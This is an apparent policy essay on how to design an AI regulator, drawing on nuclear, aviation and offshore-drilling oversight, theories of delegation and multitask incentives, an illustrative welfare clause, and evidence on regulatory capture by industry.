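The US Minerals Management Service leased offshore areas to oil companies, collected billions of dollars a year from them and inspected their rigs. In April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 workers and causing a huge oil spill. Within a month the interior secretary, Ken Salazar, ordered the agency split into separate bodies for leasing, revenue and safety. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2016 that the restructuring of the safety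 bureau had not fixed long-standing weaknesses in its investigations and enforcement.

Congress made a smaller change in aviation. From 1958, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had to promote civil aviation as well as keep it safe. After a ValuJet airliner crashed in Florida in 1996, killing all 110 people on board, Congress removed promotion from the FAA's mandate but said it did not intend to change how the agency worked. The FAA later let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX, and two crashes of that plane in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. A House committee found in 2020 that FAA managers had sided with Boeing against their own technical experts.

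It is hard to tell how much separation by itself improved safety in any of these cases. Governments usually split an agency after an accident, when they also write new rules and watch the industry more closely, so any later improvement has several possible causes. Flying also became much safer during the 38 years when the FAA had a duty to promote it. Separation removes a conflict between an agency's duties, but the agency may still depend on the industry's staff and knowledge.

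### The case against a safety-only regulator

Some supporters of nuclear power think the split did lasting damage. The blog Atomic Insights notes that many observers see the end of the AEC as a major turning point for the industry, and it complains that the NRC has only a limited legal mandate. A regulator responsible only for safety has little reason to count the harm its own restrictions cause.

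That harm could be large, because nuclear power often replaces coal and gas. Pushker Kharecha and James Hansen estimated in 2013 that nuclear plants had prevented about 1.8 million deaths from air pollution between 1971 and 2009. When Japan shut down its reactors after Fukushima, electricity prices rose and people used less heating. Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi estimated in 2019 that this caused at least 1,280 extra deaths from cold between 2011 and 2014. They thought this was more than the accident had killed, though the comparison depends on how many deaths among evacuees are attributed to the accident.

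Some safety rules also have no natural stopping point. US plants have had to keep radiation exposure "as low as reasonably achievable", even below the legal limit. Critics argue that this leads companies to spend more and more on reductions too small to measurably affect health. The NRC has also charged applicants roughly $300 per hour of staff review time, so a slow review costs the applicant more.

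NuScale, which designs small reactors, says it spent more than $500 million and two million hours of labor preparing an application, which the NRC then took about three and a half years to review. The NRC took about four years to license two new reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, issuing the licenses in 2012. Construction accounted for more of the delay at Vogtle than licensing did, taking at least another eleven years and costing more than $30 billion, over twice the original estimate.

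A 2020 study led by Philip Eash-Gates found that more than half of the increase in the cost of American nuclear plants between 1976 and 1987 came from factors outside the standard reactor equipment, such as the cost of supervising workers. Safety rules explained only part of the rise in the cost of containment buildings, though regulation may also have caused some of the supervision costs. Utilities stopped ordering new plants after 1978, a year before Three Mile Island led the NRC to tighten its rules. Faster licensing would have helped some projects, but probably would not have made nuclear power cheap.

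The complaint is still serious. A legislature could answer it by making a regulator count the lives lost through delay, without also making the regulator responsible for the industry's growth, as the AEC was.

### The NRC since 2024

Congress attempted something like this in the ADVANCE Act, which President Joe Biden signed in July 2024 after large majorities of both parties voted for it. The act required the NRC to add to its mission statement that it would regulate efficiently and not "unnecessarily limit" nuclear energy or its benefits to society. The new statement, adopted in January 2025, still begins with public health and safety, but commits the NRC to protecting them by "enabling" the safe use and deployment of nuclear technology. The word "unnecessarily" lets the NRC keep any rule that safety requires.

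President Trump's Executive Order 14300, signed on 23 May 2025, went much further. It set a goal of quadrupling US nuclear capacity to 400 gigawatts by 2050. It also directed the NRC to consider economic and national-security benefits alongside safety, decide on new reactors within 18 months and revise its regulations wholesale. Law360's *NRC Targets Red Tape In Broad Overhaul Of Reactor Regs* describes the order as directing the NRC to refocus on encouraging new nuclear power.

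Three weeks later Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, a Democratic commissioner and former chairman, without giving a cause. The law lists inefficiency, neglect of duty and malfeasance as grounds for removing a commissioner, but the Supreme Court determines how far such limits bind a president.

The rewrite covers 47 regulations, 27 rulemakings and 71 guidance documents, according to a September 2026 letter to NRC chairman Ho Nieh published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026). The letter supports a more efficient NRC but questions whether the agency has studied the combined effect of these changes on safety. One proposal would replace the "as low as reasonably achievable" rule with requirements based on defined dose thresholds.

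The NRC completed the first major change on 22 October 2026, a rule that lets companies applying for a commercial reactor license reuse safety data from reactor projects run by the Energy and Defense Departments. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* reports that supporters of the rule called the usual route slow and expensive. Opponents feared that some of the data would be classified, which could weaken civilian oversight. The NRC replied that it would still review every application independently.

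Under a second rule, hearings in which outsiders contest a license can last at most 18, 12 or 6 months, depending on the case's complexity. According to The Vanguard USA's *NRC sets six-month limit for some contested hearings* (2026), the NRC said earlier hearings had often taken years. After public comments, the NRC dropped some of its original proposals, including one that would have made opponents argue the merits of their objections before the NRC had agreed to hear them (National Law Review, *Navigating Nuclear*, 2026).

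In November the NRC moved to narrow the role of the advisory committee that Congress had strengthened after the Detroit dispute. A new rule would limit the committee to the reviews that the law requires, ending its regular reviews of the NRC's safety research. The committee would also lose its right to recommend a new regulation and get a response within 90 days. The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026) reports estimated savings of only about $390,000 a year. The rule takes effect in February 2027 unless the NRC receives significant objections by 17 December. The committee's chairman supports the rule, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026).

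The NRC is making these changes while losing experienced people. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May that "interns and fellows" would replace the senior staff who had left, according to FedScoop. The White House's 2027 budget proposal would cut nearly 200 more full-time employees.

None of this proves that American reactors have become less safe, and some of the old reviews were probably too slow. But a missed deadline at the NRC is easier to notice than an overlooked flaw, which may stay hidden for years. The NRC now has fewer experts, fixed deadlines and a national target for growth, so its officials face much the same pressure as the AEC's did in 1956, even though another department is still responsible for developing reactors.

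### An international AI agency with two aims

Since 1957, Article II of the IAEA's statute has required it to try to "accelerate and enlarge" the contribution of atomic energy to peace, health and prosperity, and to ensure, as far as it can, that nobody uses its help for military purposes. Belfield (2024) argues in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that an international AI agency should have a similar dual mandate. It would write safety standards for frontier AI, check whether developers follow them, and help more countries benefit from AI, for example by building their skills and computing infrastructure.

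Belfield expects such an agency to develop gradually. National AI institutes would first test models and share the results, and governments would turn the best practices into common standards. Auditors might eventually inspect data centers. Only countries that met the standards could import the most advanced chips.

There is good reason to combine safety and promotion at the international level, where countries can refuse to join a treaty. Most countries have no frontier AI developers of their own, so an agency that only inspected and restricted would offer them little. The IAEA's help with medicine, farming and energy gives poorer countries a reason to accept its inspections. Belfield notes that 178 of the 193 members of the United Nations belong to the IAEA.

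However, national regulators, not the IAEA, license nuclear power plants, and Article 8 separates those regulators from the bodies that promote nuclear energy. The IAEA's two aims also conflict less than the AEC's did, because a country that diverts uranium to weapons does not advance the peaceful uses that the IAEA promotes. Belfield's agency would both promote frontier AI and judge whether its development was safe, which is closer to the AEC's position. It might help poor countries use the model from the example in their schools while also writing the safety standard for that model.

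A treaty could separate safety from promotion by creating one body to set and monitor standards and a separate fund to pay for access to AI. Countries would still get help in return for accepting inspections, but the inspectors would not have to show that more people were using AI.

### How far the comparison goes

Belfield argues that training a frontier model is a very physical process, in response to critics of an "IAEA for AI" who object that AI is software while nuclear regulators deal with physical material. If past trends continue, the largest training run in 2030 could use 5 gigawatts of power and tens of millions of advanced chips. The supply chain is also unusually concentrated. Many of its steps have only one to three companies, while specialized export-controlled nuclear goods have between 6 and 59 manufacturers each.

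Training an AI model is easier to monitor than its use. A regulator cannot visit every classroom where pupils use AI, as it can visit every nuclear plant in a country. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, and notes two limits to treating chips like uranium. Chips are harder to detect because they give off no radiation, and anyone can copy a trained model once its developer releases it.

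Hatz finds that researchers who study domestic safety rules are more optimistic. They recommend a single outside regulator with a clear mandate and its own experts, reports on accidents and near misses, and a requirement that developers show in advance that risks will stay below a set threshold. These measures don't depend on AI being physically similar to nuclear power. Hatz adds that the differences can also be useful, because they help identify in advance which nuclear methods would fail.

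One such difference is that AI models are developed faster than reactors. A reactor takes years to build and then runs for decades, so an 18-month review is short by comparison. A frontier developer may release several models in 18 months, so a full review of each one would finish too late. An AI regulator would probably have to approve the developer's methods instead and keep checking the models after release.

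Measurement may be the hardest problem. Radiation meters detect exposure long before cancer appears, which lets a regulator act early. The yearly AI-free school tests proposed earlier would detect harm only once it had begun. A regulator could use developers' usage logs to estimate exposure, for example from the share of schoolwork pupils hand over to a model.

An American committee recommended the first numerical limit on radiation dose in 1934, when the evidence was still patchy. By 1948 its successor had stopped assuming that any dose was certainly safe and had halved the limit for workers. A committee could set a provisional limit on schoolchildren's use of AI in the same way and revise it as evidence came in. It would need to choose its members carefully, though, since the 1934 committee included representatives of the companies that made X-ray equipment.

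## How could a long-term welfare mandate be written so that it binds?

A mandate binds a public body only if some decisions would plainly break it. If a legislature told the AI regulator in the earlier example to "protect long-term welfare", the regulator could delay the model to protect pupils or release it at once to help patients, and either decision would fit those words.

### Tucker's tests for delegation

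Paul Tucker (2018), in *Unelected Power*, sets conditions for giving power to officials whom voters cannot remove. He thinks a need for expertise does not justify this by itself, because experts can publish advice and leave the decision to politicians. A better reason, which he gives in The Regulatory Review's *Reining in Technocracy to Increase Democratic Legitimacy*, is that officials who do not compete for votes can keep a promise that politicians would break, provided that their reputation depends on carrying out the mandate. Outsiders must then be able to tell whether the officials have carried it out, so the legislature has to set a clear goal and be able to monitor progress toward it.

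Money and Banking's *Making Unelected Power Legitimate* reprints seven conditions from Tucker's book. Tucker did not write them with AI in mind, so the verdicts in the right-hand column are not his.

| Tucker's condition | "Protect long-term welfare" from AI |
|---|---|
| The legislature can specify the goal | No. The phrase leaves open whose welfare counts, over what period and at what cost |
| Society's preferences are fairly stable and concern a major social cost | Partly. Most people want to protect children, but they disagree about how much to give up for it |
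| Politicians would struggle to keep their commitment | Yes. They would be tempted to waive a safety rule once a useful model was ready |
| The body's tools should work, and outside experts can judge them | Doubtful. Nobody knows how well delays prevent slow harms, and many experts work for developers |
| The body will not make big choices about distribution, values or political power | No. A delay helps some people at the expense of others |
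| The legislature can oversee the body and the wider system | Only if it has something to monitor |
| Society can reward officials with esteem | Perhaps, though they may retire long before anyone knows whether they succeeded |

A vague goal also lets politicians change policy by changing the people in charge. The US Securities and Exchange Commission must protect investors, keep markets fair and efficient, and help companies raise capital, and no law ranks these aims. Tucker notes that the first Trump administration appointed a chair who planned to emphasize raising capital, a change in priorities that needed no vote in Congress. He worries less about vague goals at agencies the president directs from day to day, such as the Environmental Protection Agency, because an elected person answers for them. An AI regulator therefore needs a more precise goal the more the law protects it from ministers.

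Financial stability poses a similar problem because no single number can express it. Tucker would set a standard of resilience, under which the financial system should keep providing its core services under stress and politicians should decide how much stress it must withstand. An AI law could copy this approach. For example, an inspector can switch off a pension office's model for a day and see whether pensions still go out, which is easier than judging whether the office has become "too dependent" on the model.

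### The goal that nobody measures

If a school pays teachers according to pupils' test scores, the teachers may spend less time on curiosity, creative thinking and writing, which the tests do not measure. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, built a general model of this problem. A worker divides attention among several tasks, and the employer can reward only what it can measure. When the employer rewards one task, the worker gives up more by spending time on the others.

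Suppose an AI agency has 100 staff-days a month to divide between promoting adoption and checking safety. Let *a* be the days it spends on adoption and *s* the days it spends on safety. The numbers are illustrative, and both kinds of work bring diminishing returns:

Benefit from adoption work = 10√(*a*/20)

Benefit from safety work = 20√(*s*/20)

The best division is 20 days on adoption and 80 on safety, which gives benefits of 10 and 40, or 50 in total. Officials who cared only about the public would choose it.

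Suppose a minister can see the adoption figures but not the safety benefits, and raises the agency's budget when adoption rises. If this leads officials to value a unit of adoption benefit four times as much as a unit of safety benefit, they will move 60 days from safety to adoption. The benefit from adoption doubles to 20, but the benefit from safety halves to 20, so the total falls to 40 without the minister seeing it. The reward might also make officials work harder, but with their time divided this way, they would have to work 56 percent more to bring the total back to 50.

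Holmstrom and Milgrom conclude that if a job includes a task that cannot be measured, and neglecting it would make the whole job worthless, the employer should offer no reward for the measurable task. This assumes that people will do some work without a reward, and that time spent on one task is taken from the other. Rewarding the measurable task is less of a problem when work on it also helps the other. For example, an official who makes a diagnostic model more reliable serves both safety and adoption.

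Governments can reward and punish agencies through budgets, unpleasant hearings and changes to their jurisdiction, as Biber (2009) notes in *Too Many Things to Do*. He argues that an agency will neglect goals that are hard to measure even if no industry has captured it and its officials share all of the legislature's aims.

His main example is the US Forest Service. In 1960 Congress told it to manage forests for recreation and wildlife as well as timber, and in 1976 added duties to protect the diversity of species, soil and scenery. Timber was much easier to count, and logging continued to increase through the 1980s. The Service was slow even to collect information about the spotted owl, which lives in the old forests that loggers were cutting. It changed in the late 1980s and 1990s, after lawsuits and the hiring of a more varied staff. President Reagan and congressional committees also pressed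 for more timber, so logging did not increase only because timber was easier to count, but the Service's slowness in studying the owl fits the theory well.

### One goal, ranked goals or two bodies

A legislature could give the agency a single goal, rank its goals, or divide them between two bodies. The table shows how each would work in the example.

| Mandate | Days on safety | Days on adoption | Total benefit |
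|---|---|---|---|
| Both goals, with a reward for adoption | 20 | 80 | 40 |
| Safety only | 100 | 0 | 45 |
| Safety first, with 80 days reserved for it | 80 | 20 | 50 |
| Two bodies, with 80 days for safety and 20 for adoption | 80 | 20 | 50 |

A mandate limited to safety is better than one that rewards adoption, and companies would promote their products anyway. But it gives officials no reason to count the harm caused by delay, which critics of the nuclear regulator complained about. A single goal of *welfare* avoids this problem because it covers both the pupil who loses a skill and the patient who waits for a treatment. However, officials then have to weigh these harms against each other themselves.

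Money and Banking reports that Tucker wants a "lexicographic" order for bodies with several goals, in which the second goal counts only once the body has met the first. If the first goal is simply more safety, officials can always find more to do and will never reach the second, so the ranking needs a minimum level, or floor, at which the first goal counts as met. Biber notes that the National Park Service has to put conservation ahead of visitors' enjoyment but still has to decide how much tourist development is too much. The legislature in the example cannot measure safety, so it reserves staff time instead. The reserved time is easy to check, though officials could fill the 80 days with useless work.

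Holmstrom and Milgrom favor putting easily measured tasks in one job and the rest in another, with strong rewards only for the first. An agency that promotes AI adoption could then pursue its target without taking time from safety, which would be another agency's job. But both agencies would deal with the same models, and someone would still have to decide on each release. Biber says it would be "just plain silly" to have separate agencies for logging, mining and grazing on the same land.

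He also describes an arrangement in which one agency sets a minimum standard that another has to meet, as the US Fish and Wildlife Service does to protect endangered species. Protection takes priority until the standard is met, and then the other agency may proceed. This process can be slow. When the Port of Oakland in California wanted to expand, several agencies each had a veto, and years of reviews and lawsuits failed to settle whether it could dredge the bay.

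Tucker offers a compromise in which one agency has a separate committee for each mission and most members sit on only one committee. He would allow this only if the missions are closely connected and politicians would struggle to keep their commitment to each. Promoting AI adoption does not meet the second condition, because ministers already want it. A legislature would probably do best to give the regulator a single welfare goal with a floor and leave adoption targets to a ministry.

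### Whose welfare, and for how long?

The word "people" could mean citizens, residents or everyone, and it may not include anyone unborn unless the law says so. González-Ricoy favors equality for children and a minimum standard for later generations. He rejects strict equality with distant generations partly because nobody can calculate what would make people whose preferences we don't know exactly as well off as we are. If later generations were going to be richer, strict equality could mean making them poorer.

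A minimum standard permits large losses in welfare as long as welfare stays above the minimum. If the present generation could prevent such a loss with little sacrifice, it should presumably do so. A law could therefore make the minimum a firm requirement and have the regulator weigh costs and benefits above it.

A fifty-year limit would exclude a harm in year 51, but having no limit would require officials to estimate a product's effects on people in the year 3000. One solution is to apply a fifty-year limit, roughly a pupil's working life, to ordinary costs and benefits, and no limit to the minimum standard.

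### Discounting

The discount rate can matter as much as the period. The present value of a harm *H* that occurs in *t* years, at a yearly discount rate *r*, is:

*H* / (1 + *r*)ᵗ

At a discount rate of 3.5 percent, a harm of $100 billion in 100 years counts as about $3.2 billion today. At 1 percent, it counts as about $37 billion. If prevention costs $10 billion now, a regulator should pay for it only at the lower rate.

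Uncertainty about the right discount rate favors the lower one. If both rates are equally likely to be right, the average present value is about $20 billion, which is what a single rate of about 1.6 percent would give. The midpoint between the rates, 2.25 percent, would give only $11 billion.

The argument that money can earn a return holds only if somebody invests the $3.2 billion, leaves it alone for a hundred years and then compensates the victims, and only if money can replace what they lost. A country whose people have forgotten how to run its institutions may not be able to buy that knowledge back. This is a reason to discount ordinary costs and benefits but not breaches of the minimum standard. The legislature should set the discount rate itself, because the rate determines how much present people give up for later ones, and Tucker would keep such choices away from unelected officials.

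### Uncertain and irreversible harms

A law that requires proof of harm will often make the regulator wait until the harm has happened, but a law that lets the regulator act whenever harm is possible would allow it to block anything.

Whether the harm can be undone helps to decide between these extremes. Suppose delaying a model for a year means a loss to society of 4 units, and there is a 20 percent chance that the model is harmful. If the regulator could undo the harm by withdrawing the model later, the loss might be only 5. The expected loss from releasing it would then be 1, so the regulator should release it. But if nobody could undo the harm and the loss came to 50, the expected loss would be 10, so the regulator should delay the model.

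Delay helps only if the regulator learns something in the meantime. A study with an even chance of detecting the harm would avoid an expected loss of 5, more than the 4 lost by waiting. If the chance were below 40 percent, the delay would lose more than it saved. The law could therefore accept weaker evidence when a harm might be irreversible, but require a useful study during the delay.

### Indicators

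Published figures can recreate the problem that Holmstrom and Milgrom describe. They mention a South Carolina teacher who was caught in 1989 giving pupils the answers to a statewide test to improve her own rating. A regulator whose budget depended on school results might likewise neglect whatever the tests left out. A bad figure should therefore lead to questions, as missing the British inflation target does, and a good one should not earn a reward.

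An AI regulator could publish the results of the yearly AI-free school tests suggested earlier and of drills in which essential services switch off their AI models. It should also estimate how many people are waiting for products it has delayed. Another agency should collect at least some of the data. Biber argues that a body without a conflicting mission has more reason to improve the measurements.

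The legislature would also have to pay for all this. Biber cites a 1980s estimate that tracking the population of one bird species in one national forest could cost more than $1 million a year.

### Duties and powers

A law that says the regulator "may" act lets it do nothing, which is often the easiest course under pressure. But a duty to prevent every harm would be impossible to fulfil. A more realistic duty would require the regulator to investigate when an indicator crosses a set level and to reach a decision by a deadline, while leaving it some choice of remedy.

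Biber's comparison of two American laws suggests that a duty to study harm achieves less than a duty to prevent it. The National Environmental Policy Act requires agencies to study the environmental effects of major projects but not to choose the least harmful option. It has mostly produced small improvements that required little of the agencies, and it has worked best under pressure from courts, politicians or the public. The Endangered Species Act forbids agencies to endanger a listed species' survival and lets citizens sue. Biber thinks it is probably the most effective of the tools he examines, though it leads to many lawsuits.

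### An illustrative clause

The following clause is only an illustration. It combines a single goal with a floor.

1. The Authority's sole objective is to protect people's welfare from serious or lasting harm by AI systems, taking into account the benefits that people lose through delay. "People" includes children and people not yet born.
2. The Authority must prevent any use of an AI system that it has reasonable grounds to believe will leave people unable to meet their basic needs, or leave an essential public service unable to operate without the system for a period that Parliament sets. No time limit or discount rate applies to this section.
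3. In other cases, the Authority must choose the measure with the greatest expected net benefit over fifty years, using the discount rate that Parliament sets. If several measures are about equal, it must choose the least restrictive.
4. If a harm may be irreversible, the Authority may restrict a system for up to one year without showing that the harm is likely. It must first publish a plan for a study that has a good chance of settling the question.
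5. Each year the Authority must publish the indicators that Parliament has chosen. If one crosses its threshold, the Authority must open an inquiry within 30 days. Within six months it must act or explain to Parliament why it will not.
6. If a remedy would mainly redistribute income or work, the Authority must refer the matter to Parliament, which must debate it within 90 days.
7. No adoption or growth target applies to the Authority.

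### Testing the clause on a model release

Section 2 does not apply to the model in the opening example, because the Authority has no reasonable grounds to believe that pupils will be unable to meet their basic needs. Section 4 might apply, since children cannot repeat their schooling.

The Authority would then need a study. Researchers could compare pupils who use the model with pupils who do not, and test both groups without AI, although no study can show within a year how pupils will reason at twenty-five. A complete ban would make the study impossible, because some pupils would have to use the model.

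The clause therefore supports a partial release. Hospitals could buy the model immediately, while a randomly chosen group of schools tried it for a year. The company would lose most of its school sales that year, and some pupils would wait for a good tutor. If the pupils using the model did worse, the Authority would weigh the harm under section 3. If they did equally well, the restriction would end, though a slower harm might still appear later.

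### Testing the clause on a slow loss of control

Suppose a pension office replaces its clerks with an AI model over ten years. Each software update looks harmless, so there is never an obvious moment to intervene. Under section 5, Parliament could require a yearly drill in which the office works without its model for a week, and could set a threshold of 95 percent of pensions paid on time. If that share fell from 99 to 97 and then to 94 percent, the Authority would have to open an inquiry while some experienced clerks still worked there. It could order the office to train more staff before using the model more widely. The drills would have to be unannounced, or the office might prepare a special team for them.

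A drill shows whether people can still do the work, but not whether they still make the decisions. Officials might approve every recommendation from a model even though they could work out the answers themselves. The Authority could count how often officials disagree with the model, but a low number might only mean that the model is good. The clause is therefore better at preserving officials' skills than at keeping them in control of decisions.

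It also does little about work in private companies. Every accounting firm might keep enough experts for its own needs while the profession stopped training beginners. If AI caused widespread unemployment, the main remedies would probably be taxes, income support and retraining. Section 6 leaves these to Parliament, so the Authority could force a debate on them but could not enact them.

### Too broad or too narrow?

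One objection to a broad mandate is that more goals may give an agency more freedom. The Forest Service came to support the 1960 law that widened its mandate because, as Biber notes, the law increased its discretion. A narrow mandate can give an agency too little freedom. The Atomic Energy Commission, for example, refused to regulate the warm water that nuclear plants discharged because its law covered only radiation.

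The clause is meant to avoid both problems by combining a broad purpose with narrower powers. The Authority can investigate any serious harm from AI but can restrict a system only if the tests in sections 2 to 4 are met. Phrases such as "reasonable grounds", "basic needs" and "essential public service" still need interpretation. Tucker would have the body publish in advance the principles that will guide its discretion, which would make inconsistent decisions easier to spot.

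Section 3 is the weakest part, because officials can often get the answer they want by changing an assumption. In the irreversible harm example, lowering the probability from 20 to 5 percent reduces the expected loss from 10 to 2.5, which is less than the loss from delay. The floor, the deadlines and the published indicators are harder to manipulate.

A legislature that thought this gave the Authority too much discretion could make section 3 advisory. The Authority would keep the final say on the floor and on one-year restrictions, and would publish advice on everything else for a minister to accept or reject. Advice can have some effect. A 1986 law required the US regulator of hydroelectric dams to give more weight to comments from wildlife agencies, and Biber cites research showing that the regulator then attached more environmental conditions to dam licenses. But a minister who wanted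 the new model in schools before an election could ignore the advice, and protecting pupils from slow losses above the floor would again depend on politicians who have little reason to consider those losses.

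## How does capture happen, and what resists it?

A clear mandate gives limited protection if the officials who apply it come to see each case as the companies do. Under the clause above, the Authority must judge whether it has "reasonable grounds" to expect harm, and many of the people who understand a new model work for its developer.

### Why a few companies can outweigh millions of people

In 1971 the economist George Stigler argued that regulation is usually "acquired by the industry" it covers. Suppose delaying the AI model would cost its developer $200 million and spare 10 million pupils a loss worth $40 each. The delay is worthwhile because the pupils would gain $400 million in total. But the developer has reason to spend up to $200 million to prevent it, while no family would spend more than $40 to support it, and each can hope that others will pay. *Democracy and Industry Capture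 of the Executive* calls this a variant of the collective action problem. The problem is worse for people not yet born, who cannot organize at all.

Large groups still win sometimes. Moss and Carpenter, in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, cite case studies by the political scientist Gunnar Trumbull, who found that consumers organize far more successfully than Stigler's theory predicts. News coverage helps, as it did in 1980, when Congress passed a toxic waste cleanup law despite the chemical industry's objections after reports about the contaminated neighborhood of Love Canal. A slow loss of skill among pupils is unlikely to get that kind of coverage.

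AI companies and their investors now spend heavily on elections. Leading the Future, a campaign fund backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, reported raising $125 million in 2025 to support candidates who favor light regulation. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that backs candidates who want stronger safeguards. The industry disagrees about regulation, but much of the money on both sides comes from people with a stake in how AI is regulated.

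### Information, jobs and outlook

*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that capture is more likely where technology changes fast, companies know more than regulators and a few firms hold most of the resources. All three conditions hold in frontier AI. Mehta notes that outside evaluators, including national AI institutes, often get narrower access to a model than the company's own testers. Where access is voluntary, the developer can also choose when to grant it. Google DeepMind told TIME in August 2025 that the British institute had received Gemini 2.5 Pro only after its public release.

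Officials who rely on a company's information can end up making policy that favors the company, even if they want only to serve the public. The political scientist Nolan McCarty shows this in a model that Moss and Carpenter discuss. When an industry is very complex, a well-meaning regulator may have to choose between banning an activity, ignoring it and regulating it on the industry's terms, which may still be the best option for the public.

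Officials may also go easy on a company that could later employ them. In a 2018 study, Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found that US patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them, and that those patents seemed lower in quality. But a 2015 study of lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission, led by Ed deHaan, found that those who left for private law firms had generally been tougher in enforcement. Future employers may value a reputation for toughness more than past favors, at least if the job is to defend clients against the agency.

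Similar moves are common in AI. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US AI Safety Institute, joined Anthropic in 2025. Rishi Sunak, who founded the British institute as prime minister, became an adviser to Microsoft and Anthropic that October. The British institute has also recruited senior researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. These moves don't show that anyone favored a company, and governments need people who have built AI models.

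Pay makes it hard for public bodies to keep technical staff. In 2025 the top salary on the main US federal pay scale was $195,200. Anthropic advertised research engineering jobs that year at $315,000 to $560,000, not including any shares in the company.

Officials can also come to share an industry's outlook without expecting anything in return. The legal scholar James Kwak calls this *cultural capture*. He thinks regulators are more open to people of high status and those they identify with or know socially. Regulators influenced in this way believe that helping the industry serves the public. An official who admires the engineers behind the model in the example might dismiss worried teachers as not understanding technology.

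Cultural capture is hard to prove, because an official who agrees with a company may have found its arguments convincing. It is also hard to prevent by law, because rules cannot stop officials from admiring the companies they oversee.

### Credit ratings and the problem of who pays

A regulator or auditor that depends on the industry's money has a more direct reason to be lenient. Credit rating agencies are an example. They judge how likely a borrower is to repay a bond, and until about 1970 they sold their ratings to investors, who wanted accurate ratings. Then the agencies began charging the companies that issued the bonds. An issuer wants a high rating because it can then borrow at a lower interest rate.

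Suppose a credit rating agency charges $1 million per rating and a bank brings it 20 bonds a year. If the agency gives one bond a poor rating, the bank may take all 20 elsewhere, and the agency could lose $20 million a year. A generous rating may cost the agency nothing until the bond defaults years later.

Credit ratings can become too generous even if every agency is honest. For example, a bond might have a 2 percent chance of default, which three agencies privately estimate at 1, 2 and 3 percent. The bank hires the agency that said 1 percent, and investors never see the other estimates.

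A change in who paid credit rating agencies provides unusually good evidence that funding can affect judgment. Moody's began charging bond issuers in 1970, and Standard & Poor's followed in 1974. John Jiang, Mary Stanford and Yuan Xie reported in 2012 that Standard & Poor's had rated the same corporate bonds lower than Moody's did until it also started charging issuers, after which its ratings rose to match.

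Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn found in 2011 that more competition made ratings worse. As a third agency, Fitch, gained market share, the other two gave higher ratings that were less useful for predicting defaults. The most notorious ratings were of mortgage securities before the 2008 financial crisis. The official US inquiry found that 83 percent of the mortgage securities Moody's gave its top rating in 2006 were later downgraded. The agencies had also badly underestimated how far house prices could fall, so fees were only part of the cause.

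The companies that signed the White House accord choose and pay their auditors in much the same way. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) proposes a system with stronger checks, in which AI companies must buy oversight from private regulators licensed by the government. (Clark works for Anthropic.) A company could switch regulators, but the government would set the required outcomes, audit the results and revoke the licenses of regulators that fell short. The private regulators would then compete on cost and efficiency rather than leniency.

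This could work where results appear quickly, as with accident rates for self-driving cars. It is less promising for the pupils in the example, because a lenient private regulator could collect fees for twenty years before the government learned how those pupils reasoned as adults.

### When is capture proven?

People often infer capture from the fact that an industry benefited from a decision. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, consider this far too weak, since almost any decision benefits someone. They define capture as regulation that the industry's own intent and action repeatedly direct away from the public interest and toward its own. To prove it, a critic should do three things:

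- Set out an account of the public interest that others could show to be wrong.
- Show that policy moved away from that interest and toward the industry's.
- Show that the industry sought the change and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused much of it.

Some famous evidence fails this test. In 1892 the lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president not to try to abolish the new railroad regulator, because it would come to share the railroads' view. Olney was only making a prediction, though scholars have quoted his letter for decades as proof of capture. A more recent example is the Minerals Management Service, which regulated offshore drilling before the Deepwater Horizon disaster. Christopher Carrigan found that voters and legislators had also pushed it toward the industry, partly by giving it conflicting aims.

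The test is demanding, and Carpenter and Moss accept that it will miss some real cases. It works poorly for cultural capture, because officials can absorb an industry's outlook without anyone intending it. Secret lobbying also leaves little evidence of intent.

Under this test, lobbying over the EU's AI Act is strong evidence of influence but not yet of capture. Cédric O, a former French minister, co-founded the AI company Mistral and then lobbied for a provision that would have exempted it from some of the Act's requirements, so intent and action are clear. But the final Act kept its heaviest duties for models with systemic risk and exempted open-source models only from some lighter ones, so policy shifted only partly toward what he wanted. People also disagree about whether such exemptions serve the public by helping smaller competitors.

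A precise mandate makes capture easier to detect. If pupils' test results crossed the threshold in the illustrative clause and the Authority opened no inquiry after meeting the developer, critics could point to the duty it had neglected without having to argue about the public interest.

Carpenter and Moss also distinguish weak capture, which reduces the benefits of regulation, from strong capture, which leaves the public worse off than with no regulation. Suppose a regulator prevents harm worth 100 and costs society 40, for a net benefit of 60. If industry influence reduces that benefit by 20, the public still gains 40, and abolishing the regulator would be a mistake. If it reduces the benefit by 70, the public loses 10 and should replace or abolish the regulator. Carpenter and Moss suspect that strong capture is rare, so evidence of some industry influence is usually a reason for reform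 rather than abolition.

### What studies of AI policy have found

For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues held 17 interviews in early 2024 with AI policy experts from government, academia and civil society. None of the experts they contacted worked for a company developing general-purpose AI. Interviewees most often said that companies influenced policy by setting the agenda (15 interviews), advocating directly (13), influencing academic research (10) and controlling information (9). The status of industry figures and influence through the media each came up in seven interviews.

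Most interviewees nevertheless did not think US AI policy had been captured. They worried mainly that companies would obtain weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using regulation to keep out competitors, the danger that Stigler emphasized. The sample was small and not random, and the interviews took place before most AI rules existed, so the counts reflect what informed observers noticed in 2024 and do not measure how well each method worked.

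*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) looked for similar patterns in 100 news articles and found 249 cases that fit one of 27 mechanisms. The most common involved claims such as "regulation stifles innovation", followed by violations and contentious interpretations of existing laws.

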